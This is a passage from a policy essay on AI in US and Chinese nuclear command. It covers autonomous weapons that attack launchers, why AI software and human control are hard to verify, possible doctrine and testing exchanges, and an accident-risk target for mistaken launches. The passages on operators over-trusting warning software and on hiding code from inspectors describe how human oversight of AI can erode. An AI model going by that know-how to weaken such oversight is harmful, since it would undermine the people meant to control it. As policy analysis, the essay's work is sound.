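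Advance approval can also be a matter of degree. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, described to ChinaTalk a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their targets without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works this way today. McGuire expects AI would probably make many decisions once a nuclear war had started, and insists on a human only for the first decision. But he would be comfortable with a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. Such a ban would be fairly easy to write because it applies to the weapon and not to the state of a war.

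In the most troublesome case, drones armed with conventional warheads search for mobile missile launchers and destroy several that carry nuclear missiles. Vaddi explains that a military would want such drones because they could reach a launcher quickly, and the United States would no longer need to reserve a nuclear weapon for it. But the country that lost the launchers might fear for the rest of its arsenal and consider using it. Lin gives a similar example, in which an AI system has the authority to attack satellites that support both conventional and nuclear forces.

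The 2022 and 2024 texts don't apply here, because the attacker has made no decision about nuclear weapons. Bessent's remark might apply if the strike counted as a "major military action", but the attacker could say that the officer who sent out the drones that morning was "involved". A better rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking nuclear launchers, warning satellites or command links. Sisson and Jiang have proposed something similar for AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. But neither country will tell the other which of its mobile launchers carry nuclear missiles, so each would have to keep autonomous weapons away from anything that might be nuclear. In a war over Taiwan, that could protect a lot of conventional missiles too.

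*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavski, 2025) argues that governments should go beyond the "human in the loop" and settle how much control they require and where the red lines are. The cases above show that adding a few words to a promise could settle much of this, but each addition would force a government to rule out something its military may want.

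### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Nuclear arms control has mostly limited things that are visible from satellites, such as missile tests and the construction of submarines and missile silos. An AI program runs inside a building, so inspectors would have to go in and examine the code that was actually running. Lin thinks a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. It could also install a different version after the inspectors left. Even honest access might not help much, because what a machine-learning system has learned is stored in a vast number of parameters that people generally can't interpret. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

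Human control is difficult to verify for another reason. An inspector might be able to confirm that a launch requires the president's codes, but not that the president would question a confident recommendation from a computer.

Secrecy also protects the officers who check warnings. To prove that they check every one, a government would have to show where they work, what data they receive and how they report their conclusions. An enemy could then try to kill them, cut their communications or feed them false data. A government that feared this might give more authority to software or to lower-ranking commanders so that its forces could still respond, which would weaken the control that the inspection was supposed to confirm.

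How much the lack of inspections matters depends on what a government could gain by cheating. Lin's main concern is AI that could help destroy another country's forces, for instance by finding its submarines. Secretly keeping such a system after promising to give it up could give a government a large military advantage. A country with survivable submarines would gain very little by secretly letting a machine launch missiles, and would be exposed to the machine's mistakes. So the lack of inspections is a strong objection to a ban on submarine-hunting AI but a fairly weak one to the Lima sentence. Software that filters warnings falls in between, because cheating would save time and staff.

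### What the two governments could exchange

The two governments could start with the commercial testing standards that are already public. Perry World House argues that AI's military effects depend more on how an organisation uses a model than on what the model can do. If that is right, the governments would benefit most from exchanging rules and habits, which are less sensitive than code.

- **Doctrine:** Each government could publish which of the six stages require a person's approval, without describing the equipment. The parallel glossaries from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue would help each side understand what the other meant.
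- **Testing standards:** They could agree that warning software must pass tests based on the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, which are already public, and that the people who built the software must not run the tests.
- **Training rules:** Each could tell the other how often its crews practise with software that gives wrong advice, or with the software switched off.
- **Joint exercises:** Officers from both countries could play through a crisis between invented states with invented software. They might behave more cautiously than usual in front of a rival, but they would at least see which questions the other side's officers ask.
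- **Safety reviews:** Each could examine its own systems in secret and publish only the scope of the review and its general conclusions.

The safety reviews are the easiest place to begin because they need no agreement. The European Leadership Network's *From risk to reduction practical steps for safer nuclear systems* proposes regular "fail-safe" reviews, which France and Britain could carry out alone or together. It also includes a framework governments could use to assess new technology in their own nuclear command systems.

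Lin offers criteria that such a review could use. An AI application is less risky if mistakes would do little harm, if civilians already use something similar, and if people have time to check the output. The risk is also lower if the output has a clear right answer to compare it with, if the rest of the system can work without the AI, and if someone can limit the damage when it fails. Software that predicts when a bomber part will wear out meets nearly all of these conditions, while software that recommends a strike during an attack meets hardly any.

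A government could lie in any of these exchanges. But a false account of how thousands of people train would be harder to maintain than a false statement about one program, because the other side's spies could check it against what they learned elsewhere.

Perry World House argues that slow military adoption of AI leaves time for agreements, which is more convincing for some stages than for others. Strategic Command already calls AI integral to its data analysis, so a rule on filtering would have to change existing practice. There is no public evidence that AI recommends nuclear strikes to a president. Limits on systems that do so would be much easier to agree on before either military has bought one and trained its staff to rely on it.

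### A limit on accidents

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that governments promise a result instead of a procedure, using civil nuclear power as their model. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. The operator could choose how to meet such a goal. Saltini and Pan suggest that the United States and China could aim to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million per year.

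To estimate the risk, analysts would follow an error through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system reports a non-existent attack once in ten years. Backup systems miss the error one time in 100, the officers on duty miss it one time in 100, and the leader orders a launch on the false report one time in 100. The annual risk of a mistaken launch is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10 million. If the officers came to trust the software and missed half of its errors, the risk would rise 50-fold to one in 200,000, even though the same people would still be in the loop.

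This is a good argument for measuring how well people catch errors instead of counting them, but nobody knows the real figures. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below one in 10 million per year would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. Analysts would have to estimate each step separately, and there is hardly any relevant data on the step that matters most here, how often officers in a crisis would believe a wrong warning. Multiplying the estimates also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Saltini and Pan accept that a confident estimate may be impossible. Even then, a government could use the method to compare two designs for its own system, though it couldn't use the result to reassure a rival.

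### Was the promise too cheap to matter?

Some critics think this effort addresses the wrong danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader, least of all an authoritarian one, would let a machine make the most important decision of their life. In China, the authority to launch rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who has little reason to share it with software. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military to suppliers, none of which concerned nuclear decisions, though public requests would probably leave out such work anyway. It concludes that Biden and Xi found it easy to give up something "they would never have considered anyway", and that arms control should deal with hypersonic missiles, which can leave leaders only a few minutes to decide.

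Much of this is right, and the Lima sentence has not visibly changed either country's forces. When McGuire first suggested an American promise in 2021, Pentagon officials asked, "Why would anyone do that?" He thinks the promise got into the 2022 review partly because officials had more pressing things to argue about. Vaddi won't call the Lima sentence an agreement, and Perry World House says governments have not formally committed to renouncing machine launch.

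But the promise took a long time to negotiate, so it wasn't easy to obtain. Soviet officials also discussed a fully automatic mode for Perimeter, and two American analysts proposed something close to one in 2019, so it is too strong to say that nobody has ever wanted automatic launch. AI Frontiers itself lists the Biden-Xi statement and section 1638 of the 2025 defence act among the reasons machines won't get launch authority. Neither is an enforceable ban, so AI Frontiers overstates both, but if they are barriers at all, they aren't "purely symbolic".

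A promise can also affect what a military buys. If the policy requires an officer to confirm a warning, the military can write into its contract that the software must stop and wait for confirmation. Adding that step after delivery would be slower and more expensive. The promise should have this effect on contracts, but no public contract shows that it has.

The promise also helps officials who want to resist weakening human control. An officer whose superior wants to remove a confirmation step to save 90 seconds can point to a written policy, which is less risky for the officer's career than objecting personally. The promise gives outsiders a specific policy to ask about, too. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the policy of keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions had not changed, according to Vaddi.

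Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a pledge before Lima, call the Lima pledge "a valuable first step" in War on the Rocks and say that much work remains. Jiang's request for a shared definition of meaningful human control builds on that pledge. This is probably the best argument for a promise that is easy to make, because it gives both governments an accepted sentence to which they can add harder cases. The argument would fail if they stopped there. Saltini and Pan warn that such promises create "a false sense of security", and the danger is greatest in the early stages of a nuclear decision, where the Lima sentence doesn't apply and the militaries most want AI.

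A second easy promise might therefore be worth making. Washington and Beijing could agree that approval given before a warning doesn't count as human control. As far as outsiders know, neither has a system that would break this rule, so agreeing now would require almost no change from either. Agreeing would be harder in ten years if one of them had built such a system by then.
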